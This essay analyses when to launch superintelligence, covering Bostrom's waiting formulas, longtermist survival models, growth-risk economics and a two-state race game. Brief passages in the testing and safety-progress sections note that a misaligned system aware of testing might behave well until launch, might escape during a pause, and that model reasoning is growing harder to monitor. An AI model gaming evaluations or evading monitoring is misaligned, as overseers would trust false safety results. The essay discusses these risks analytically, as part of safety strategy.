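Bostrom's basic timing model looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life on average. He keeps the death rates from his rule for launching now or never, and adds the assumption that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion every year. The best wait is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

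The wait t* is in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), and m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). If research cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), the same rate expressed continuously. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

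If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is about 5.4 times p0. A starting risk of 5% gives 0.27, so people should launch now. A starting risk of 20% gives 1.07 and a wait of about eight months, and 50% gives 2.68 and a wait of about 9.4 years. Any wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

The 19% comes from comparing the risk that another year of research removes with the loss from deaths during that year. At a risk of 50%, the research removes 5 percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only 1.25 points. At a risk of 5%, the research removes half a point and the loss is about 2.4 points. The two are equal at a risk of about 19%. How long people would live after a successful launch hardly matters, because someone who dies waiting loses the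 same future as someone who dies in a failed launch. Even if people lived for ever afterwards, the break-even risk would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

Other rates of progress give very different waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
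| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a slip that a reader of his online version spotted.)

The wait is longest when research reduces the risk slowly, but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Much faster or slower progress shortens it. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so further waiting soon gains little. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting a year from 50% removes half a point of risk but loses 1.25 points to deaths. Waiting at that rate of progress is worthwhile only when the risk is so high that most of those who die in the meantime would have died in the launch.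 With no progress at all, people should launch at once unless the risk is above the 97% limit.

Getting the timing wrong does less harm than these precise figures suggest. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. The same reader calculated that waiting 11 years would still leave people with 1,008 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. Waiting 20 years, about twice as long as necessary, would give about 813 years, roughly 100 fewer than the best wait, while launching at once gives 210 fewer. So when the risk is high, a planner who is unsure of the date does better to launch too late than too early.

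The model's death rate is also too high for short waits. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million annual deaths among eight billion people, but Bostrom's own count is about 62 million, or 0.78%. Most people alive are young and will die decades from now, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in forty dies each year. With 0.78% in place of 2.5%, his formula still justifies launching at once from a 5% risk, but it gives a wait of about 11 years from a 20% risk and about 20 years from 50%. The two waits are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. Bostrom doesn't make this correction, but it favours waiting longer and matters more than most of the refinements he adds.

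### Adding what a successful launch would cost

Entailed losses make each year after the launch less valuable and so lengthen the wait. With q0 and q1 again standing for the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, the formula becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1 × q0/q1)]

Bostrom's more general formula reduces to this one when people value later years as much as earlier ones. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It grows only to 9.7 years if each year of life after the launch is half as good as a year before it. If each year is a tenth as good, the best wait is about 12.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 14%.

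These losses matter more to people who doubt the promised medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be about 19.5 years even with no loss of quality. A loss of one fifth would lengthen it to about 26 years.

In the formula, the quality of life after launch is the same however long people wait. But people could use the time to prepare, for instance by building the leisure culture that Bostrom recommends for a world without jobs. Waiting would then improve life after launch as well as safety, so the wait should be longer. However, weaker AI can displace workers and erode institutions before any launch. If people lost their work and influence during the wait anyway, they would have less to protect by waiting.

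### Impatience, caution and changing death rates

People who care less about later years should usually wait longer, because they give less weight to the centuries a launch might bring and more to the decades they already expect. In Bostrom's tables for 10% progress, discounting each year by 3% lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years when the starting risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years when it is 50%. Discounting also makes the losses that a launch entails matter much more. A loss of one fifth of life's quality raises the 11.3 years to about 15.

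When progress is slow, discounting can change the best plan completely. With a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching now to waiting 142 years. At the model's death rate, about 97% of the people now alive, whose interests the model includes, would be dead by then, so for them the wait would be the same as giving up superintelligence.

Discounting shortens the best wait instead if life after the launch would be far better, because an impatient person also wants the better life to start soon. If each year of that life would be ten times as good, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years with it.

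Risk aversion lengthens most waits moderately. Bostrom considers a case in which the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. If life after the launch is twice as good and people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait is 6.7 years. If extra years also add less and less value, at the middle rate he takes from health economics, the best wait is 8.4 years. Even cautious people in this model accept about a 21% chance that everyone dies, because getting the risk much lower takes too long.

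The death rate could change before the launch. If ordinary medicine halved it, the best wait in the basic model would rise from 9.4 years to about 15.3. If new weapons or a major war doubled it, the best wait would fall to about 4.3 years. Bostrom expects that any sudden change around the arrival of AGI would be for the worse, since AI could quickly spread the means to make bioweapons, while new treatments need years of trials. But the prospect of a medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait even before it arrived. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he suggests, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive.

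One commenter on the online version complained that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because how much people lose by waiting depends on that likelihood. Bostrom answered that the field has progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as one more reason for any pause to come as late as possible, when such AI would be most useful.

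### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing before the launch

The basic model has safety improving at the same rate every year, but researchers may learn much more once they can examine the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until AGI exists, and the second is a deliberate pause between having it and putting it into full use. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence here.)

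During the first phase, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. At the start of the second, they can probe the real system, restrict it, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as they solve the easier problems. One of his schedules for a pause that begins today works out as follows:

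| Part of the pause | Yearly rate at which risk falls | Risk at the end, starting from 20% | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 34.8% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Afterwards | 2% | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |

Waiting about sixteen months nearly halves the risk, and waiting another five years removes less than a quarter of what is left. Assuming a 3% discount rate, moderate risk aversion and life twice as good after the launch, the best pause is zero for an initial risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

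Suppose that AGI would normally take another five years, during which the risk would fall by 5% a year from a starting point of 20%. If developers could have AGI immediately, they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. If they couldn't speed it up, they should pause for about nine months after AGI arrived and launch at a risk of about 9.4%. The slower route takes four and a half years longer and lowers the risk by about one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, the deaths and discounting over those years outweigh that gain.

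This is the reasoning behind his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice doesn't apply at every level of risk. With the same five-year schedule but a starting risk of 80%, people should use the whole five years and then pause for another 2.2 years. But if AGI were 20 years away, some acceleration would be best even with a starting risk of 99%.

The recommended pauses depend heavily on the assumed schedule of progress. Many last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. A different assumption about when the easy problems run out would lead to different pauses.

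The case for hurrying also assumes that rushing to AGI makes the system more dangerous only because developers skip some research. Haste might also leave them with a design they understand less well. The system also has to be safe to keep during the pause. If it could escape, or if thieves could copy it, some of the risk that Bostrom assigns to the launch would begin as soon as the system existed, and researchers would want to do more of their safety work before then. Finally, somebody has to be able to stop at the right moment, and a pause can go wrong in many ways.

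### Testing during the pause

In the models so far, the planner knows the risk and only has to wait for it to fall. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, the true risk of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the true risk at that moment.

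On the schedule in the table, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. The planner should lower this estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails, then revise it again after each further result. The planner now launches when the estimate is low enough compared with what another period of work and testing would bring, rather than on a date picked in advance.

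Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. On the schedule in the table, it moves the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the five slower years bring 10% progress instead of 5%, testing moves the average launch from 6.3 years to 4.2, at a slightly higher risk, because planners no longer hold back systems that keep passing. Testing raises expected value by less than 4% in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. He attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

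Bostrom also assumes, optimistically, that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail his tests. A misaligned system that knew it was being tested might behave well until launch. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would not change the 40% estimate, and a planner who trusted the result would launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure.

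### How fast safety is improving

The results of these models depend almost entirely on the rate of safety progress. If the initial risk is 50%, the best choice in the models is to launch now if progress is 1% a year, and to wait more than nine years if it is 10%. Bostrom assumes various rates to compare the results and doesn't claim to have measured any.

The best hope for fast progress is that AI systems will do much of the safety research, which is also one source of his windfall. Anthropic is pursuing this through work on automated alignment research by Chen Yueh-Han and others (August 2026). Automation could make much of this research happen sooner. But a laboratory can run many more experiments without making a launch much safer if the experiments address easy problems or nobody can tell good results from bad ones. METR found that its staff could use none of the AI evaluations that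 models designed, which is a warning because designing evaluations is itself safety work. Models may speed up only the parts of alignment research that have checkable answers, so people would still have to do the parts that need judgment.

OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor, which suggests slower progress. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch plans that its final answers don't reveal. When they can't follow it well, they lose one of their better ways of checking a system. Researchers could improve their methods every year and still fall behind if each new system is harder to inspect than the one before.

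This matters most for the safety windfall, because access to the real system produces rapid progress only if researchers can learn a lot by examining it. If the windfall disappeared and the risk fell by 5% a year both before and after AGI, a year's pause after its arrival would reduce the risk no more than a year's delay beforehand, and the delay would avoid having a dangerous system present during that year. The automation work and the monitoring problem don't provide a yearly percentage, but they are reasons to doubt any confident estimate, including a low one.

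Short delays reduce risk only slightly at ordinary rates of progress. If a launch today carried a 20% risk and progress reduced that risk by 10% a year, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would lower it to about 19.8%. At the 70% annual rate that Bostrom imagines for the first months of a pause, the same delay would lower it to 17.4%.

A deeper objection is that nobody can measure how fast the risk is falling. Counting failures would require launching many superintelligences, and nobody has launched one. To detect a 10% reduction in risk, researchers would have to tell, for example, a 20% risk from an 18% one, but present estimates run from under 1% to near certainty. A commenter on Bostrom's online version noted that his answers for how long to wait range from zero to about a thousand years, and didn't know what to take from them.

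In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said readers shouldn't focus too much on the exact numbers, because the models mainly illustrate patterns of reasoning. That is reasonable, but it means the tables can't support any particular launch date. A stronger reply is that people can't avoid making some judgment about the rate of research progress, because choosing whether to launch now or wait means betting on whether another year of research would achieve enough to be worth the deaths in that year.

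His formula also works in reverse, which makes the judgment easier. Instead of estimating the rate exactly, a planner can ask whether it is above the level at which waiting starts to pay:

| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting, at the model's death rate (2.5%) | The same, at the actual death rate (0.78%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 3% |
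| 50% | 2% | 0.6% |

To justify waiting, someone who thinks a launch today would carry a 50% risk needs to expect only some progress from research, while someone who puts the risk at 5% needs to expect fairly rapid progress. At the actual death rate, a person who puts the risk at 20% should wait if research lowers it by more than about 3% a year. Automated research might well lower it that fast, although the gains could be lost if systems become harder to monitor. The table leaves out discounting and entailed losses, both of which would usually reduce the rate of progress needed to justify waiting.

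Repeating the calculation every year doesn't delay the launch if safety improves as expected, although another commenter worried that each new answer would be to wait and the planner would never launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Five years later, the risk is about 30% and the remaining wait is 4.4 years. Planners would keep postponing the launch if the expected progress failed to appear or if they kept finding that they had underestimated the risk, but then they would have a good reason to postpone it.

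Bostrom describes a worse kind of delay, in which people put off the launch for no good reason. He compares it to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water every time. Such delay could happen even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then others of the same age will have replaced them.

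## Counting future generations

Most of the waits in Bostrom's 2026 models are short because the models count only people already alive, some of whom would die during any delay. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. It makes safety much more important than speed, because a generation that dies waiting still leaves descendants, unlike one killed by a failed launch. The classic argument for putting safety first nevertheless begins with a case for speed.

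### The price of a second's delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that the stars are pouring out energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimates how many people for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10^13 stars (ten trillion). A planet-sized computer running on one star's energy might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support

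10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at once. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster costs roughly 10^29 lives. Someone who doubts that simulated people would be conscious can count biological ones instead. With ten billion people around each star, a second's delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Suppose a settled supercluster would flourish at a steady level for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 1% of that future, or ten million years of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he says that a one-point cut justifies a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a fifty-year delay is worthwhile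 if it lowers the risk by five millionths of a percentage point. The number of lives per second doesn't affect the comparison, because delay and extinction both lose lives at the same rate.

Bostrom adds that his conclusion holds with "some degree" of discounting, but the rate has to be tiny. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, the whole future is worth only about a hundred present years, and cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year. At 3%, it justifies four months. Most utilitarians think a life matters just as much if it comes later, so the effect of discounting doesn't trouble them. An official who applied ordinary economic discount rates to human survival would reach a very different conclusion.

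The 2003 paper also has a short section on people already alive, which anticipates Bostrom's later work on timing. If none of them could live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put their chance of living that long below 1%, because medical advances might reverse ageing. Someone who cares only about existing people should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

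### How far the risk should fall

A simple model turns the impersonal view into a waiting rule. Suppose the only aim is to reach a successful launch, after which humanity is safe for good. Let s be the state risk, the yearly chance of extinction while people wait. Let p be the risk that a launch kills everyone, which falls at a yearly rate r as research improves. If people launch after t years, humanity comes through with probability

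e^(−st) × (1 − p)

Waiting another year puts a successful future at risk from other dangers, which costs about s × (1 − p). It also makes the launch safer, which gains about r × p. The two are equal when

p = s/(s + r)

so people should launch once the risk has fallen to that level. With a state risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year (an r of about 0.105), the level is 0.94%. Starting from a 20% risk, reaching it takes about 29 years. Bostrom's timing formula for people now alive gave eight months.

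The two rules have almost the same form. Bostrom's rule compares safety progress with the rate at which individuals die, which is 2.5% a year in his model. This one compares it with the rate at which humanity might die out, which is 0.1% a year. Because humanity doesn't age as individuals do, much smaller safety improvements are enough to justify waiting under this rule.

| Yearly state risk | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
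|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.09% | 38 years | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.94% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | None | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.0% | None | 79 years | 170 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.14% | 5 years | 7 years | 8 years |

The views differ most clearly when research reduces the risk slowly. If a launch today carried a 50% risk and research reduced it by only 1% a year, the best choice would be to launch at once under Bostrom's basic model but to wait 170 years under the impersonal rule, by which time everyone now alive would be dead.

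Launching superintelligence too late does relatively little harm. In the 29-year case, humanity's chance of surviving is 80% if it launches today, 81% after eight months, 96% after 29 years and still about 90% after a century. A planner would have to wait more than 220 years to do worse than by launching now.

In the model, it is never best to give up superintelligence permanently, however dangerous the launch. A constant state risk eventually kills everybody, so a launch with any chance of success is better than waiting forever. This result depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can end the state risk. If vaccines and arms treaties could also end it, a permanent ban might be the safest choice.

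The model also assumes that a successful launch removes every other danger. Suppose instead that a yearly risk s′ remains afterwards, and that people want humanity's future to be as long as possible. They should then launch when p reaches

(s − s′)/(s + r)

If superintelligence removed only half of a 0.1% state risk, the level would fall to 0.47% and the wait would grow from 29 years to about 36. If superintelligence raised the state risk, they should never launch. Nielsen fears it might do so by spreading "recipes for ruin".

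### What a surviving civilisation could still miss

Losses from a successful launch also count, and gambles provide a way to compare them with extinction. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, calls the best achievable future "eutopia". It counts another future as half as good as eutopia if getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of extinction. Likewise, a future nine tenths as good as eutopia is as good as a 90% chance of eutopia and a 10% chance of extinction. So if an otherwise safe launch would certainly and permanently reduce the value of humanity's future by a tenth, launching is as bad as running a 10% risk of extinction.

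Whether a loss is permanent matters far more if we count future generations than if we count only people now alive. If surgeons lose their work and their grandchildren adapt, the loss might last fifty years out of a billion, but if humanity permanently lost self-government, every later century would be worse. So someone who takes the impersonal view should worry more about whether a loss could be undone than about how painful it would be at first.

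A loss that makes every successful launch worse by the same proportion doesn't change the best launch date, so the wait stays at 29 years. But if more time would let people prevent the loss altogether, a long wait would be justified. At an annual state risk of 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving another 105 years, so people could wait up to that long to save a tenth of the future's value.

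This method won't suit everyone. Forethought acknowledges that some reasonable moral views treat certain outcomes as impossible to compare, so a person who thinks self-government can't be traded off against other values still can't include it in the calculation. Others may agree that a gamble has better prospects than a sure thing but think, much as Häggström does, that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

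A tenth may also be far too low. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, an expected future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising the future's expected quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival. If the chance of survival were 95% and the expected quality 5%, making the future as good as possible would add 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

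In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) call this the SF model because it multiplies Surviving by Flourishing. MacAskill suspects the two are linked. A world that barely escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so rescuing it may preserve a worse-than-average future.

A civilisation could survive and still miss nine tenths of what it could have. Forethought imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, on a restored Earth and beyond it. These people could still own conscious machines and treat them much worse than they should. Or they could give votes to machines that reproduce quickly, and then lose whatever was distinctive about human values. If several things matter and their effects multiply, small faults compound. A civilisation that got five such things 80% right would reach only a third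 of its potential (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33).

This argument also depends heavily on size. On some views, a galaxy of flourishing people is billions of times better than one happy solar system, so a future with only the happy solar system achieves almost none of the possible value. Forethought accepts the startling consequence that people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Anyone who would rather have the wonderful future for certain has good reason to reject the 10% figure as well.

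MacAskill's practical advice is to prevent any small group from using AI to concentrate power, and to give advanced AI good values as well as making it corrigible, meaning it accepts correction. He thinks humanity should aim first for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish and the important choices are still open. He concedes that improving the long-term future may be harder than preventing extinction, and considers this the best argument against his approach.

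If a year of preparation raised the expected value of the future from 10% of the best possible to 10.02%, the gain would be twice the loss from a 0.1% state risk. Waiting would then be worthwhile even if a launch were already perfectly safe. But waiting would do harm if it gave a few companies or governments time to entrench themselves.

### Arriving sooner or going somewhere better

Improving where progress leads is different from making progress happen earlier. Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents history as a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment, with the area under the curve as history's total value. Faster progress gets people to later points on the curve sooner. If humanity's values become fixed at some stage, improving them beforehand could raise the curve for millions of years.

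Economists usually treat bringing progress forward as a clear gain, since people at every later date are better off than they would have been. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, replies that its value depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner. Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and that the first is worth 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 1,000. Skipping the first year brings all later progress forward by one year. If the end date is fixed, for instance by the ageing of the sun, humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains a final year worth 1,001. If humanity's own technology will destroy it on reaching a certain level, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains nothing.

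Ord thinks that people's ignorance about how humanity will end undermines the general case for faster progress. He would put more effort into advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. Superintelligence makes the question more pressing because launching it could end humanity or protect humanity from ending in some other way.

### When faster growth is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute the common assumption that stagnation is safe. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth would make people both richer and safer.

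The version of the paper from December 2024 sets out the model in full. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that every level of technology, A, carries its own yearly danger, δ(A). The total danger on the way through all the levels is

X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress, and humanity survives with probability e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time that people spend at each level, and so halves X. For example, if a dangerous stage lasts a century and carries a 0.2% risk each year, the total risk is 18%. Getting through it in fifty years cuts that to 9.5%.

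If no level of technology is safe enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of growth. In this simple model, faster growth can therefore lower the total risk but never raise it, while stopping permanently makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would end in catastrophe.

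They also think, as Jones does, that people become more careful as they get richer. The yearly risk would then rise as technology advances and fall once people became willing to pay for safety, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the yearly risk today is about 0.1%, which matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An added danger of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel that gain.

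That additional danger would be a transition risk, the subject of the rest of their argument. Suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total danger changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the total stays the same because each step is equally risky at any speed, but if ζ is 2, the total doubles because each step is more dangerous when taken faster.

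The two kinds of danger pull in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that crossing a dangerous period takes a century at the normal pace. State risk contributes 0.1 to X, and transition risk, with ζ at 2, contributes 0.2. At speed v, with the normal pace as 1, the total is

X = 0.1/v + 0.2v

The chance of catastrophe is 26% at the normal pace, 36% at twice that pace and 26% at half of it. The safest pace is about 30% slower than normal, which takes 141 years and lowers the chance to just under 25%. If the transition risk were a quarter as large, the safest pace would be about 40% faster than normal. Stopping completely is never the safest choice in this model as long as there is any state risk.

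Launching superintelligence looks much more like a transition risk. In slides on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of one. Hurrying also leaves less time for safety research, which is likely to make each step more dangerous.

Others resist this conclusion. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, reads the paper as dismantling much of the argument for a pause, and claims that when danger exists, "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". This overstates the paper's findings. A passage that the newsletter quotes warns that faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

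The work of Kulveit and colleagues suggests a better reason for doubt, though they don't make this objection themselves. Gradual disempowerment has no single launch, and people's influence could shrink with every year they spend alongside advanced AI, so it resembles a state risk. But moving quickly through such a period helps only if it ends in safety, and Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete plan for achieving that.

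A more promising argument for speed is that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats superintelligence as a transition risk, but notes that synthetic biology could one day let anybody cause a catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity survive that danger, so it would be better to have one first. The paper adds that people could instead slow dangerous biology and advance the defences against it, so that the defences come first, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. They could then delay superintelligence without being left unprotected against synthetic biology, provided they can tell the two kinds of research apart and slow the dangerous kind.

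Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first result also assumes that acceleration speeds up everything, including safety policy. In one of their counterexamples, danger grows with technology while safety policy improves on a fixed timetable. Accelerating the technology alone can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. This is uncomfortably close to a world in which companies double the pace of AI research while legislatures work no faster than before.

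In their model of transition risk, a government that sees progress speeding up may tighten its precautions so much that the total danger falls, even when faster progress makes each step riskier. This relies on precautions that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses. It doesn't work for equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately, and they admit that their model exaggerates the effect. They also say that their findings are not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since one way growth helps is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

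Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, doubts that wealth would make governments so careful. Responding to the first draft in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that a country afraid of conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it is. According to a review of the 2020 draft, Yudkowsky also worries that adding teams and computers helps more in building unsafe AGI than safe AGI. If so, general economic growth helps work on unsafe AGI more than work on safe AGI.

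### Possible people and enormous numbers

Many people don't think a person who might exist has any claim to be brought into existence, so they don't see a universe of empty planets as a waste. They still have to explain why it is wrong to burn the cheap coal in Shiller's argument.

Even philosophers who count possible people disagree about how to count them. On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. Suppose a civilisation creates a billion digital minds that live briefly and happily, each with a lifetime welfare of 5. On the total view, which sums everyone's welfare, they add 5 billion to the world's value. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, they subtract 5 billion, because each life falls 5 short. The simulated people who fill Bostrom's supercluster could make the future much better or much worse, depending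 on how long they live and which view is right.

Some of the case for caution rests only on the interests of people now alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations are given no value. But a long delay is harder to justify to people now alive than safety spending is, because some of them would die before superintelligence could benefit them.

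Another doubt is how long the future will last. The astronomical figures require existential risk to fall almost to zero and stay there. If it remained at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would survive for another thousand years on average, and a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would be worth about ten years' delay rather than ten million. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that writers mostly assert, with little argument, that the present is a brief "time of perils" and that safety will follow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their Kuznets curve as the missing argument. It works only if extra money loses its value faster than under log utility; otherwise, catastrophe is certain in their model even with the best policy.

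The 29-year wait depends much less on the length of humanity's future than Bostrom's ten million years does. Suppose humanity could last only another thousand years, but a successful launch would remove the state risk for all the years that remained. Even if the years before the launch had no value, the best wait starting from a 20% risk would still be about 22 years. The rule requires a future much longer than the wait, and a thousand years is long enough.

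Counting future lives sharpens the dispute over multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. On the lower of Bostrom's two counts, a billion years would contain about 10^30 lives. An action that reduced the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then be worth ten billion lives, more than are now being lived. Nobody could tell whether an action had so small an effect, or even whether it made extinction more or less likely. An AI company could use the same multiplication to defend launching tomorrow, and its opponents could use it to defend almost any method of stopping the company.

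The risks in this debate are mostly much bigger than that. Waiting for the risk to fall from 20% to 0.94% cuts it by about 19 percentage points, and people can care about a one-in-five chance of extinction without relying on strange mathematics. The objection is stronger against someone who thinks a launch carries a one-in-a-billion danger but still wants to delay it, or someone who gives the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right but still decides everything by its enormous numbers.

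Someone torn between the two views can avoid this by limiting how much each counts. Suppose a perfectly safe launch today scores 1 on both views, everyone's death today scores about 0 on both, and the views have equal weight. With a 20% starting risk, 10% yearly safety progress and a 0.1% state risk, the best wait is about six and a half years, and the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 10%. With other weights, the best wait ranges from eight months to 29 years.

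## Allowing for rivals

The waiting times in Bostrom's models assume a single planner who decides for everyone. In practice, several companies and at least two states might build superintelligence, and the best launch date for humanity may be a poor choice for any one of them. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, which makes the best wait 9.4 years in Bostrom's basic model. A laboratory plans to wait that long, then learns that a competitor will launch in three years, when the risk will be about 36%. Waiting won't protect anyone, including the laboratory's own staff, from that launch. If the laboratory launches a month before its competitor, the danger is nearly the same, and the laboratory gets the profits and the influence. The competitor can reason the same way and move its own date forward, and as each tries to launch first, most of the 9.4-year wait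 may be lost.

A government can end such a contest between companies on its own territory by making them all wait, but it can't make another great power wait. The best-known models of the race are therefore mostly about two states.

### A game between two states

All the numbers in this game are invented. Two states each decide whether to try to build superintelligence or hold back. Building it first adds 100 to a state's score, and being beaten to it subtracts 50. If both hold back, each scores 0. If both try to build it, each has an even chance of being first. The probability of a catastrophe is p whether one state tries or both do, and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from each state's score.

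If both race, each can expect to score

(1 − p) × (100 − 50)/2 − 1,000p = 25 − 1,025p

A state that builds alone can expect 100 − 1,100p, and the state it beats can expect −50 − 950p.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Both race | Building alone | Holding back while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 14.8 | 89 | −59.5 |
| 5% | 0 | −26.3 | 45 | −97.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −180 | −120 | −240 |

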